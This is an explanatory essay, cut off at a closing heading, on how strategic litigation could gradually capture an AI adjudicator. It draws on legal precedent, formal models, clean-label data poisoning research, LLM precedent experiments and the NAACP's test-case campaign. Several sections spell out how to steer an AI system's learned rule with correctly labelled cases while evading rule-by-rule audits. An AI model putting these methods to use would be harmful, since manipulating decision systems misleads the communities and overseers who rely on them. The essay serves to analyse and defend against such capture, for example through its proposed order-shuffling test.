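# How strategic litigation and accumulated precedent could slowly capture an AI adjudicator

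## The adjudicator, its past rulings and what slow capture means

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides disputes between self-governing communities and enforces its decisions. The communities hold different values, but all live under a charter, a fixed text of shared rules that limits what a community may do to its neighbours and its own members. When two communities disagree about what the charter allows, the adjudicator interprets it and rules, and it may consult the record of its past rulings to do so. Slow capture is the danger that a rich community, or a bloc of several, could exploit that record to shift the charter's meaning one dispute at a time without changing its text.

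Nobody has built such an adjudicator, although AI systems already help decide some disputes between people. The evidence on slow capture therefore comes from human courts, formal models of how courts make law, and tests of current AI systems, and anything beyond that evidence is argument.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how settlers of other star systems might govern themselves, sketches a similar arrangement. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an AI strong enough to enforce a universal code on whatever colony the probe founds. The code would protect property rights and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise settlers could live as they chose, and could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with people in other systems. Forethought worries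 that a code too broad and too hard to update could close off moral progress, and that one too thin or too easy to update would let rogue actors find loopholes in it or rewrite it. The authors would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman enforces only the narrow code. Slow capture would make such a guarantee meaningless without changing the code's text, because the same words would come to permit or forbid different things.

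As *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, even precise rules become ambiguous when someone applies them to a situation the drafters did not foresee. The American legal system deals with this ambiguity partly by ranking its sources of law (federal law overrides state law), partly through agreed methods of interpretation, and partly by binding courts to earlier courts' decisions.

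### Precedent and the ways around it

A precedent is a past ruling used as a reason for deciding a later dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026), an essay that treats AI models as close relatives of judges, borrows an old dictionary definition on which a precedent can serve later cases as an example or as a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses a well-known British case to show how much a ruling can leave open. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though she had no contract with it. The product was a beverage, but it was also an article for human use and a thing that can injure people if someone makes it carelessly. The decision covers few later disputes if it is read as a ruling about beverages, but an enormous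 number if it is read as a ruling about carelessly made things. The court's reasoning usually favours one level of generality, though not always, and later parties have every incentive to argue about it.

Stare decisis (Latin for standing by things decided) is the practice by which a court treats its past rulings as binding on itself and on courts below it. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away property that he holds for somebody else, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing and suspected nothing, to give it back. A later judge may think that the recipient should have kept it, but under stare decisis must still order the next such recipient to return the property. Courts in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, follow rulings even when they believe them to be mistaken. For an adjudicator with no courts above or below it, only the part of the doctrine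 that binds a court to its own past rulings would apply.

Courts can avoid following a precedent by overruling it or by distinguishing it. A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new dispute differs in a way that matters. For example, if the next recipient of trust property has already pledged it as security for a loan, the court can rule that someone who relied on the gift to her detriment may keep it. The formal limits on distinguishing are light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new ruling must retain the factors on which the old one rested and must still produce the old result on the old facts. A court can distinguish a precedent even if it has no power to overrule it.

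A court overrules a past ruling by declaring that it no longer counts as a precedent. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled its earlier decisions recognising a constitutional right to abortion. The majority, in a passage that Caputo quotes, called adherence to precedent a norm but "not an inexorable command". Courts that can overrule themselves generally look for something worse than an ordinary mistake before overruling, such as a plainly wrong ruling.

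Distinguishing is more useful than overruling to a party that hopes to move the law without attracting notice, because overruling is announced. A series of narrow, defensible distinctions can leave an old ruling formally intact but governing very little.

### Three regimes

How much such a party can gain from the record of past rulings depends on how much weight the adjudicator's designers give that record. They could have the adjudicator decide every dispute from the charter, as though it had never ruled before. People treat most of their own past decisions this way, reconsidering them on the merits when someone raises a doubt.

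Alternatively, past rulings could be persuasive only. A ruling would then count as evidence of the right answer, and as good evidence if able parties had argued the case with enough time and information. French law officially takes roughly this position, holding that legislators make law and judges merely apply it. The French law of civil wrongs rests on five short articles of the civil code, and a judgment that cites none of them is defective. Yet lawyers regularly cite a vast body of earlier cases in court, and in substance those cases are part of the law. *Precedent as Permission* argues that rulings without binding force can still carry weight because they give judges a shortcut to a fairly good answer and shield judges who follow them from political pressure. Judges can therefore converge on past decisions without a duty to follow them, and an AI adjudicator might do the same if its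 past rulings were only persuasive.

Under the third regime, past rulings bind the adjudicator. Even a mistaken ruling settles any later dispute that falls within it, unless the adjudicator distinguishes or overrules it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best argument for following even mistaken rulings is predictability, because people can plan around a rule they know will hold. Fairness between parties is a reason to stick with one of several acceptable answers, but it doesn't entitle anyone to have an error repeated.

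The regimes differ by degree. Caputo mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a civil-law doctrine under which decisions gain something like binding force only after a long series of similar ones. A bloc facing that doctrine would need a line of favourable rulings, while one might be enough under strict stare decisis.

### An illustration: the price of leaving

Suppose the charter forbids communities to "unreasonably hinder" members from leaving, and some communities levy an exit charge. The charge is a share of the leaver's wealth, from 0 (leaving is free) to 1 (the leaver forfeits everything). A dispute arises when the community a leaver wants to join challenges the charge.

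The highest charge that the adjudicator permits, *c*, starts at 0.30, so someone who owns 200,000 in the communities' shared currency can lose at most 60,000 by leaving. A bloc of communities that wants to keep its members would like *c* to rise, say to 0.50, so that the same person could lose up to 100,000. The bloc is a repeat player, meaning that it expects many similar disputes and so cares about the rule as well as the result. It can accept losing a dispute, or drop one, if that improves its position in the next ten.

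The wording has a real counterpart in the US Constitution, which prohibits "unreasonable" searches. Callander and Clark (2017) build their model of judicial learning around that phrase in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*. Judges see the facts of a search, such as where it took place and how far it went, and must decide from them whether it was reasonable. In the model, they can rank cases only roughly beforehand and don't know how reasonable a search was until they have examined it. Exit charges are simpler because a single number ranks them. Using them leaves out much of what makes real law difficult, but it makes any movement in the rulings easy to see.

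If a community now charges 0.34, an adjudicator that decides afresh compares that charge only with the words "unreasonably hinder". If past rulings are persuasive, it also considers whether the reasons for allowing 0.30 still hold at 0.34. If past rulings bind, the earlier ruling settles a charge of 0.30 but not one of 0.34, so the adjudicator has to extrapolate, which means deciding a dispute that no precedent covers by its similarity to those already decided. If it permits 0.34, that ruling also binds, and a charge of 0.38 then has a closer precedent than 0.30.

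### Capture and honest development

If *c* climbs from 0.30 to 0.50 while the charter stays the same, the reading of the charter has drifted. Drift is not necessarily bad. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans contracts "in restraint of trade", and the courts worked out over decades that this covers price-fixing and tying one product to the sale of another. Eighteenth-century English lawyers were optimistic about this kind of process and said that the common law "works itself pure", meaning that real disputes gradually expose bad rules and lead courts to replace them. Exit charges could develop in the same way. If communities begin to pay for long and expensive educations, members start to leave the week after they graduate, and repeated disputes show that 0.30 no longer covers the cost, a rise to 0.40 would be a response to a real change in circumstances.

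The literature on regulators offers a model for telling the two apart. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires that regulation be repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". On this definition, capture is a claim about causes, and many accusations of capture never establish one. Slow capture should also be defined by its cause, as drift in one party's favour that is due to that party's control over which disputes are decided, when, and on what arguments. This definition leaves out the public interest, since communities with different values may not agree on what it is. It also leaves out intent, because a bloc that settled its weak disputes merely out of caution would push *c* upwards as much as one with a plan.

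Under this definition, slow capture can happen without bribery, tampering or a single indefensible ruling. The definition also doesn't imply that it is wrong to litigate strategically, which means bringing a dispute mainly for its effect on later disputes. The NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, did this to fight school segregation, and few people now think it should not have.

*Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani 2021) makes the same point with a formal model. Cases fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, and the best rule for society is at 1/2. The case the court hears fixes the rule at that case's position. If chance alone picks the case, the rule lands on average 1/4 away from the best one. A litigator with her own preferred rule may refuse a set number of cases before chance takes over. If she can refuse only one, she never worsens that average, however extreme her views,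 because the cases she most wants to avoid lie at the far end of the line and are bad for society too. With a very large number of refusals, she can wait for a case almost exactly where she wants the rule. The rule then ends up about as far from 1/2 as her preferred rule is, and if that distance is more than 1/4, society would have done better without her. The model leaves out accumulation, because one case settles the rule for good, but it does show that a party's control over the docket and the harm done by that control are separate quantities.

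### A test, and the missing baseline

The definition suggests testing whether the adjudicator would read the charter the same way if the disputes had arisen by chance, come in another order, or been brought by others. Suppose *c* has reached 0.50. Engineers could in principle run a copy of the AI adjudicator on the same disputes in shuffled order and see where *c* ends up. They could also draw disputes at random from every quarrel over exit charges, including those the parties settled, or keep the same disputes and change who brings and argues them. For a human court, this is only a thought experiment because nobody can rerun its history.

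The obvious objection is that there is no neutral sequence of cases to compare with. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that ordinary dockets are already unrepresentative. Disputes tend to reach appeal when both sides think they can win, so courts see far more borderline cases than routine ones. A rule that works 99 percent of the time may look broken to judges who see only the other 1 percent. Mistakes also tend to last, because a clear ruling, even a wrong one, discourages the lawsuits that might correct it. In one of his examples, the US Supreme Court set a general standard for expert testimony in a case where the expert blamed the design of a tyre that its owner had driven bald. Schauer offers such cases as proof that the distortion happens and leaves open how common it is. If he is even partly right, disputes that arose by chance are also a skewed sample.

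The order in which cases are heard can also shape the law. Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that stare decisis makes law explicitly path-dependent, meaning that where it ends up depends on the route it took. In Callander and Clark's model, path dependence arises even when the court is honest and expert and no one is acting strategically. That court also stops hearing new cases after a finite time, so the law rests on the cases it happened to hear. Judges may even follow one another into error by deferring to earlier rulings and ignoring their own information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews this idea and reports an important doubt from the legal scholar Eric Talley, who thinks the necessary conditions seldom hold, partly because judges explain themselves in written opinions.

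An adjudicator bound by its own rulings could therefore fail the order test with no one manipulating it, so a difference between two sequences does not by itself prove capture. The test is still useful because accidents of order and deliberate control should produce different patterns in the results. Suppose a thousand random shuffles of the disputes produced values of *c* between 0.22 and 0.41. An actual value of 0.50 would then be hard to attribute to chance ordering. If replacing the bloc's choices of timing with random ones brought *c* back into that range, the bloc's control would be the likely cause. This inference would neither require knowing the correct value of *c* nor reveal it.

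The comparison would miss a bias common to every sequence, such as one that arises because poor communities never bring disputes at all. And if the shuffles ranged from 0.10 to 0.80, the test could hardly ever show capture, since almost any reading would fall inside that range. But such a wide range would itself be a warning that whoever controlled the order of disputes could steer the interpretation of the charter in almost any direction.

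## Choosing which disputes to bring

A bloc that controls which disputes reach the adjudicator might shift how people read the charter even if the adjudicator decides every dispute correctly. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, study this possibility in a mathematical model of a common-law court system. They call the model highly stylised and warn that it may reveal nothing about American courts in all their complexity. Its advantage is that only the choice of cases varies.

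### A court that learns from another court's rulings

The model has three actors. A high court decides cases by a fixed rule, *h*. Lower courts do not know *h* and see only the high court's past rulings, from which they learn a rule, *f*, that agrees with all of those rulings. A strategic litigator wants the lower courts to apply a rule, *g*. She chooses which cases to bring before the high court but cannot influence how it decides them.

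Each case is a point *x* that represents its facts, and each rule assigns every point a win or a loss for the plaintiff. The litigator cares about some range of future cases, and adds cases to the record to minimise the probability that *f*(*x*) differs from *g*(*x*) for a case drawn from that range. She does not value winning in itself. She usually has to choose from a finite pool of real disputes, because nobody can litigate a hypothetical one, though some of the results assume she can bring any facts she likes.

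An AI adjudicator would have no lower courts, but others could rely on its record of rulings as lower courts do. Communities might consult the record before setting an exit charge, and a cheaper copy of the adjudicator might use it to settle routine disputes. The adjudicator itself would be relying on the record if it extrapolated from its past rulings instead of returning to the charter. The model applies to all of them because it describes what readers of such a record can be led to believe.

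### Moving the exit charge with two disputes

In the simplest version of the model, a single number describes each case, and the lower courts decide a new case the same way as the most similar past one. Computer scientists call this a nearest-neighbour rule.

Suppose the adjudicator has not yet ruled on an exit charge and, reading the charter afresh, would permit any charge up to 0.30 but no higher. The bloc arranges two disputes, winning one over a charge of 0.30 and deliberately losing one over a charge of 0.90. A nearest-case reader would then find a charge of 0.55 lawful, because it is 0.25 away from the permitted charge and 0.35 away from the forbidden one. The limit is now the midpoint, (0.30 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.60. Someone who owns 200,000 could lose 120,000 by leaving, twice what the adjudicator would allow if it read the charter afresh.

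The bloc needs the defeat to set a limit. If the record held only the ruling that allowed a charge of 0.30, that ruling would be the nearest precedent to every charge, and the reader would let a community take everything a leaver owned. Other communities would very likely challenge that. The bloc chooses the limit by choosing where to lose. A defeat at 0.70, for example, would put the limit at 0.50. The bloc could not push the limit above 0.65, because it cannot win above 0.30 or lose above 1.

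An existing ruling against a charge of 0.40 would hold the limit to (0.30 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.35, and the bloc could not raise it by bringing more disputes. The gap in the record between the highest permitted charge and the lowest forbidden one therefore determines how much the bloc can gain.

The adjudicator's own rule doesn't change in this example. A leaver who disputed a charge of 0.55 would win, provided that the adjudicator went back to the charter. Both of its rulings were right, and only people who extrapolated from them are misled.

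The bloc levies exit charges and others challenge them, so it would have to stage the dispute it loses. One member could set an exit charge of 0.90, and another member, which the leaver wants to join, could object. *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025) models a similar strategy, in which defendants create test cases to force a ruling that clarifies the law.

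People do litigate knowing that a loss may help them, but usually to prompt political change rather than to place a legal boundary. Depoorter (2013), in *The Upside of Losing*, argues that a defeat can dramatise an injustice and provoke a public backlash, which may lead legislators to reverse the decision. NeJaime (2011), in *Winning Through Losing*, describes advocates who use a loss in court to frame appeals to other branches and levels of government. Both mechanisms depend on somebody outside the court who can change the law. They are evidence that litigants will accept a defeat for a long-term purpose, but not that anyone has used one to place a legal boundary. Depoorter also points out that the defeat harms the actual plaintiff, whose interests may conflict with those of the organisation funding the case. A bloc could solve that problem by compensating the member that loses.

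### Why a good plan can look like a bad one

Dutz and colleagues make four observations about the nearest-case model, each with a small diagram. Round numbers make them easier to follow.

A litigator can gain from bringing a case that the high court is certain to decide against her wishes. Suppose she and the high court disagree about every possible case. She wants plaintiffs to lose in 95 percent of cases and win in the other 5 percent, and the high court would rule the opposite way in each. There are no precedents yet, and without any, lower courts let every plaintiff win. If she brings a case from the 5 percent, the plaintiff loses, although she wanted that plaintiff to win. But the lower courts now have one precedent, a loss, and apply it to everybody. They agreed with her about 5 percent of cases before the ruling and agree about 95 percent after it. The bloc's defeat at 0.90 is a milder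 example, because a bloc that wants a limit of 0.60 has no objection to a ruling against 0.90.

Choosing whichever case helps most at the moment can do permanent damage. Suppose a community wants readers to put the exit limit at 0.40, the adjudicator's own limit is 0.30, and the record is again empty. If future charges are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a reader who permits everything is wrong about 60 percent of them from the community's point of view. After any defeat, a reader would forbid everything and be wrong about only 40 percent, so the community's best immediate step is to lose a case. But if it loses at 0.41, the most it can do afterwards is win at 0.30, which puts the limit permanently at 0.355. A win at 0.30 and a defeat at 0.50 would have put the limit at exactly 0.40.

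Planning two cases at a time can fail too. Suppose a litigator wants exactly what the high court wants, which is for plaintiffs to win in the two outer thirds of the line and lose in the middle third. The lower courts start by letting every plaintiff win, so they are wrong about one third of cases. Two wins would change nothing, and two losses would make them wrong about two thirds. A win and a loss would create a single boundary, which can correct the middle third only by getting an outer third wrong. Three cases, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, would produce exactly the right rule, but a litigator looking for a helpful pair would find none and bring no cases.

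A litigator sometimes has to make the lower courts less accurate before she can make them more accurate. Suppose the high court rules against plaintiffs below 0.50 and for them above it, except that they also win between 0.20 and 0.30. The record has a loss at 0 and a win at 1, so the lower courts put the boundary at 0.50 and get only the exception wrong, which is a tenth of the line. A litigator who wants them to recognise the exception wins a case at 0.25. The lower courts then let plaintiffs win everywhere above 0.125 and get 27.5 percent of the line wrong. Any other single case would also have increased their errors. But if she follows that win with losses at 0.15 and 0.35 and another win at 0.65, the lower courts reproduce the high court's rule perfectly.

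An observer who checked after each ruling whether the law had moved in the bloc's favor could therefore see defeats and backward steps even when the campaign was going to plan.

The best plan is hard to guess, but a computer can find it quickly. A bloc with 40 disputes can select from them in about a trillion ways. Dutz and colleagues avoid trying them all by using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Their algorithm sorts the disputes from lowest to highest and builds the selection from left to right. Adding a dispute to the right of those already chosen doesn't change the reader's rule to the left of the previous rightmost choice, so the algorithm never has to reconsider that part of the line. For each dispute, it stores the smallest error the litigator can achieve if that dispute is the rightmost one she brings, which it calculates from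 the errors stored for the disputes to its left. It then picks the smallest of these errors, unless bringing no disputes would be better. The work grows with the square of the number of disputes, so 40 disputes require roughly 1,600 comparisons. With a small change, the algorithm can also find the best plan with at most *k* cases.

### Disputes with several features

Real disputes differ in more than one respect. In another version of the model, each case has *d* features and the lower courts separate wins from losses with a flat boundary, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. Many boundaries may fit the record, so the lower courts choose the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest win and the nearest loss. This is a standard machine-learning method called a support vector machine (SVM). Rulings further away don't affect the boundary.

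A goal is achievable if some set of cases would make the lower courts adopt it exactly. Dutz and colleagues prove when this is possible for a litigator who can bring any facts she likes. It depends on the angle between the directions in which each of the two rules becomes more favourable to plaintiffs.

- If the angle is more than 0 and less than 90 degrees, the goal is achievable as long as no past ruling lies where the two rules disagree or exactly on the litigator's boundary.
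- If the angle is 0, so that the boundaries are parallel, no past ruling may lie closer to the litigator's boundary than the distance between the two boundaries.
- If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the goal is out of reach. The high court's answers always tilt an SVM at least slightly in the high court's own direction.

The exit charge is an example of parallel boundaries. The bloc's goal of 0.60 is 0.30 away from the adjudicator's limit, so the plan works only if the record contains nothing between 0.30 and 0.90. The ruling against 0.40 falls in that range, so it defeats the plan.

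A litigator can reach any achievable goal with two cases. She chooses a win and a loss on opposite sides of the boundary she wants, equally far from it and directly across from each other. If no other ruling is closer to that boundary, these two alone determine what the lower courts learn. The courts learn the boundary that stays furthest from both cases, which runs halfway between them.

With two features, the bloc would not need an extreme dispute. Suppose the adjudicator still rules only on whether the charge exceeds 0.30, but the record also lists how many years' notice each leaver had to give. The bloc wins a dispute over a charge of 0.29 with 0.49 years' notice, and loses one over a charge of 0.31 with 0.51 years' notice. Both rulings are correct and neither looks odd. But the two disputes differ as much in notice as in charge, so an SVM gives the features equal weight and permits any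 case where charge plus notice is less than 0.80. A community that demanded no notice could then charge almost 0.80. One earlier ruling against a charge of 0.50 with no notice would prevent this, because the bloc's rule would permit that charge.

If a litigator cannot achieve her goal, or has only a finite pool of disputes, she can look for the closest achievable one. In this setting, an SVM's boundary never depends on more than *d* + 1 rulings, so she only needs to try every group of that size or smaller, although the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features.

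Dutz and colleagues also consider a high court that has changed its mind, perhaps because new judges have joined it. Some old rulings conflict with its present rule, but it discards precedents only when a new ruling leaves no flat boundary that fits the whole record, and then it discards as few as it can. The theorem shows that a litigator with an achievable goal never needs more than 2*d* + 1 cases, where *d* is the number of features, however many old rulings are in the way. Bringing every obstructive old dispute again might take far more. With two features, she needs at most five cases. Two of them place the boundary as before, and the others leave the court unable to keep the old rulings without contradicting itself. Each further feature adds two cases with opposite extreme values of that feature and the same outcome, so that no consistent boundary can give the feature any weight.

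The nearest-case rule offers no such shortcut, because only a new dispute with identical facts displaces an old ruling. If the adjudicator had once forbidden a charge of 0.40 but would now permit it, the bloc would have to bring another dispute over a charge of exactly 0.40. Winning would raise the limit from 0.35 to 0.65, if the next lowest forbidden charge was 0.90. In both versions, the litigator rather than the court decides when the court reconsiders its outdated precedents.

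### Teaching and poisoning with correct examples

Computer scientists also study how to choose examples for a benign purpose. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the right rule picks examples from which a learner can work it out. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of learning a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner given random examples needs on the order of 1,000. One that chooses its own questions needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher needs only two examples, one just on each side of the cut-off. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu, Zhu and Ohannessian, 2015) shows that two examples are also enough to teach an SVM. Dutz and colleagues build on this result.

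Teachers normally supply the answers they want the learner to give, but the bloc uses the adjudicator's own answers to teach a rule that the adjudicator rejects. The bloc's opponents could make the record reflect the adjudicator's real limit just as efficiently, with only a permitted charge of 0.30 and a forbidden one of 0.301.

The attack most similar to choosing disputes strategically is clean-label poisoning, in which an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to an AI system's training data so that the system later makes a particular mistake. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes such attacks on image classifiers, which used about 50 poisoned images when the whole network was retrained. It notes that an attacker could leave these images on the web for a data-collection program to pick up. *SAGE* (2026),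 a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, calls these attacks stealthier than ones that falsify labels because each example still matches its label. Attackers usually alter the examples slightly, whereas a litigator can use disputes as they are. But an auditor who checked the adjudicator's rulings one at a time would also struggle to detect the manipulation, since every ruling would be correct.

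A learner's vulnerability depends on how it fills the gaps between examples. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of learning an interval on a line. One learner guesses the largest interval that fits the data, and an attacker can make it misjudge almost any point when the correct interval is empty. The other guesses the smallest, and correctly labelled additions can only make it more accurate. Applied to exit charges, the second approach would permit nothing above the highest charge already permitted, so the limit would stay at 0.30 whatever the bloc lost. But a reader who followed this rule could be too strict. If the highest permitted charge on record were 0.10, the reader would forbid a charge of 0.25 that the adjudicator would allow, and communities opposed to exit charges would benefit from keeping higher permitted charges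 off the record.

A record full of randomly chosen disputes would also protect readers, at least when one number describes each dispute. After 100 random rulings, the gap around the true limit would typically be a hundredth or two wide, and the bloc could move the limit readers infer only within that gap. The protection weakens when more features describe each dispute. Blum and colleagues prove that an SVM can need a number of random examples that grows exponentially with the number of features before it is reasonably safe from even one added example.

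### How much depends on the assumptions

The litigator in the model knows both the high court's rule and how the lower courts learn. The bloc could manage knowing less about the adjudicator's rule, because the outcomes of extreme disputes are easy to predict. Winning at 0.10 and losing at 0.90 would put the limit at 0.50, whether the adjudicator's real limit was 0.20 or 0.40. Disputes near the real limit are riskier. If the bloc had won at 0.30 and then brought a dispute at 0.35, hoping to win again, it would lose and lower the limit to 0.325.

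Choosing which disputes to bring is harder when a bloc doesn't know how readers of the record will learn from them. Zhu and colleagues use the example of teaching the slope of a straight line through the origin. One accurate point is enough for a learner who simply fits the data, but a learner who shrinks every estimate towards zero will get the slope wrong from the same point. A teacher who is unsure which kind of learner it faces can ask the learner to predict new examples and adjust the lesson to the answers. A bloc could test readers of the record in a similar way.

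Readers might also consider a ruling's reasons as well as its outcome. Dutz and colleagues acknowledge that the lower courts in their model never see the high court's reasons. If the adjudicator had explained that 0.90 was unlawful because it exceeded what the community had spent on the leaver, nobody would need to guess at a midpoint. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) used cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test whether a precedent's arguments or its facts do more to determine later outcomes. It found that the facts mattered more for some provisions, and it found some evidence that these provisions involve less straightforward legal concepts. "Unreasonably hinder" could well be such a concept, so written reasons may help least with the charter's vaguest terms.

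Current AI systems do not use precedents the way a nearest-case rule does. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to decide borderline requests, such as refund claims, under written policies. Each model saw three past cases alongside the request. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by about 42 percentage points on policies paraphrased from real ones. In a separate run, where the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 9 points. Precedents at 0.30 and 0.90 would be distant from a charge of 0.55, so they might have little effect on a model like this.

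In the same experiment, the facts of past cases pushed decisions the other way. With the recorded decisions hidden, cases that deserved approval made DeepSeek approve 26 points less often than cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside them. The two effects partly cancel when the record is accurate. DeepSeek approved 44 percent of requests shown beside correctly approved cases, 29 percent of those shown beside correctly denied ones, and 55 percent when it saw no past cases. The bloc can add only correctly decided disputes, so the relevant difference is 15 points rather than 42. Cases that deserved denial, shown without their recorded decisions, raised approval by about 7 points, but Yao and colleagues could not distinguish that from no effect, so it is only weak evidence that a defeat at 0.90 would make 0.55 look moderate. These were brief decisions about small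 claims, and an adjudicator that deliberated at length might use precedents differently.

The separation between the two levels of court matters as much as how the lower one learns. If the adjudicator decided every dispute from the charter, the bloc could mislead only those who relied on the record without asking for a ruling. That might still help the bloc, because a leaver who believes that 0.55 is lawful may pay and never complain. If the adjudicator extrapolated from the record, it would start making the same mistake, and its mistaken rulings would become precedents.

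The disputes a court hears can also change its own rule. In a fuller version of Shahshahani's model, the court knows the best rule but sometimes bends it to avoid a hardship that the law does not recognise. His example is Cindy Lee Garcia, who acted briefly in what she thought was a desert adventure film. The film-makers dubbed over her lines to insult the prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats. She sued YouTube to remove the trailer, claiming copyright in her performance. Under settled law she should have lost, but a panel of a US appeals court ruled for her in 2014. The full court reversed the decision the next year. A bloc could try to exploit this kind of sympathy by defending its exit charge in a dispute where the community was poor and the leaver rich. Dutz and colleagues leave this effect out, so their results would apply even to a high court that sympathy never swayed.

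The assumption that most favors the litigator is that nobody else files cases. A rival could undo the bloc's work on exit charges by winning a single ruling against a charge of 0.31, which would lower the limit from 0.60 to 0.305. *Learning the Law Together* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2023) models judges who learn the law case by case. In the model, the order of cases affects doctrine along the way, but doctrine eventually converges on the best rule, at a speed that depends heavily on what litigants do. If enough communities brought disputes about exit charges, the gap that the bloc exploits would probably close.

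The communities that challenge exit charges might not want to bring these disputes, however. They are the plaintiffs, and in Parameswaran and Samuel's model, clarifying the law usually benefits defendants, so plaintiffs settle or abandon claims even when litigation costs them nothing. While the law is unclear, a cautious community may charge less than the adjudicator would allow. Challengers would lose that advantage if a ruling rejected a charge of 0.31 but confirmed the community's right to charge 0.30. Each challenger might therefore leave the correcting dispute to someone else, and the bloc's two rulings would remain the nearest precedents.

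## Bringing disputes in a planned order: the NAACP campaign

In the model by Dutz and colleagues, the record is a set of rulings whose order seldom matters. Order matters a great deal to lawyers who bring test cases, because a court that would refuse a large change may accept a small one and later extend it. The best-known example is the NAACP lawyers' campaign against segregated schools in the United States, which ran from the early 1930s to 1954. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws". The accepted meaning of those words for schools changed completely during the campaign, without any change to the text.

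The precedent the NAACP had to overcome, *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), had itself come from a test case. In the 1890s a citizens' committee in New Orleans wanted to overturn a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. As Linder (2000) recounts in *Before Brown*, the committee's members thought judges might sympathise more with someone who looked white, and Homer Plessy, who did, took a seat in the white carriage. The US Supreme Court instead upheld the law and approved "separate but equal" facilities. A direct challenge to segregated schools had also failed in 1849, when Charles Sumner argued before the highest court of Massachusetts that separate schools could never be equal.

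### The money and the plan

In 1930 the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund, pledged the NAACP $100,000. Robert Carter, who joined the NAACP's legal staff in 1945 and later became a federal judge, wrote that the fund paid out only about $20,000. The figure comes from his review of *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*, a history by the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. The money paid for three months' work by Nathan Margold, a New York lawyer who proposed attacking segregation in public schools wherever it was accompanied by unequal provision. The NAACP could not afford to keep him after that.

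Charles Houston, who had rebuilt Howard University's law school to train black lawyers, took charge of the campaign in 1935. He planned first to expose how unequal the schools were, then to make real equality too expensive for the states, and only then to attack "separate but equal" itself. He also moved the starting point from public schools to graduate and professional schools. In 17 of the 19 states that required segregation by law, no state institution offered black students graduate or professional training, so nobody could claim that provision was equal. Linder adds that judges had been to law school and knew its value, that the black community needed professional leaders, and that a handful of adult students alarmed white southerners less than mixed primary schools would have.

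Houston had already shown that he considered the order in which to bring cases. In 1933 he defended a black man charged with murder in Virginia, and the jury convicted the man but spared his life. Critics wanted Houston to appeal because the state had kept black people off the jury. He refused, partly because his client did not want to risk a death sentence at a second trial and partly because he preferred to raise the jury question in a less sensational case that would meet less resistance.

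### Murray, Gaines and a missing plaintiff

Donald Murray, a black graduate of Amherst College, asked the courts of Maryland to make the state university's law school consider his application on its merits. He won, and in 1936 Maryland's highest court upheld the order. It reasoned that the state had chosen to teach law but had excluded one race, and that its only law school therefore had to admit him. The court found Maryland's scholarships for study in other states inadequate, but did not decide whether a more generous scheme would have been enough.

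The victory bound only Maryland. A party that has won cannot appeal, so to get a national ruling Houston needed a case that he would lose in the state courts. That case came from Missouri, where the state university's law school had rejected Lloyd Gaines because of his race. Gaines had graduated from Lincoln University, the state's college for black students, which had no law school. Missouri's supreme court distinguished Murray's case because the state had declared that it would set up a law school at Lincoln when one became necessary, and because it would pay Gaines's fees in a neighbouring state in the meantime.

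In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court drew on the Maryland ruling to reject both distinctions. It held that an unfulfilled promise of a law school was not enough, and that Missouri could not meet its duty of equal treatment by sending people to Kansas or Iowa. It also made no difference that few black residents wanted to study law, because the right belonged to each person individually. But the justices did not overturn *Plessy*. Gaines was entitled to admission only "in the absence of other and proper provision" for him within Missouri. They also set aside his argument that a degree from the state's law school would carry prestige with his future clients.

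The next dispute would therefore be about what counted as proper provision, and it arose in Missouri at once. The legislature voted $200,000 for graduate and professional courses at Lincoln, and in September 1939 a law school with four teachers opened in a rented building in St Louis. Houston prepared to argue that it was not equal to the university's law school. In October his side called Gaines to testify, but nobody could find him, and the court later dismissed the case. Gaines had left his lodgings in Chicago one night that March, saying he was going out for stamps, and nobody has established what happened to him.

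Houston tried again with Lucile Bluford, who wanted to study journalism at the University of Missouri. A judge ruled against her because she had not first asked Lincoln University to provide a course, and the state's supreme court agreed. The US Supreme Court did not decide another case of this kind until more than nine years after its ruling for Gaines.

### From Sipuel to Brown

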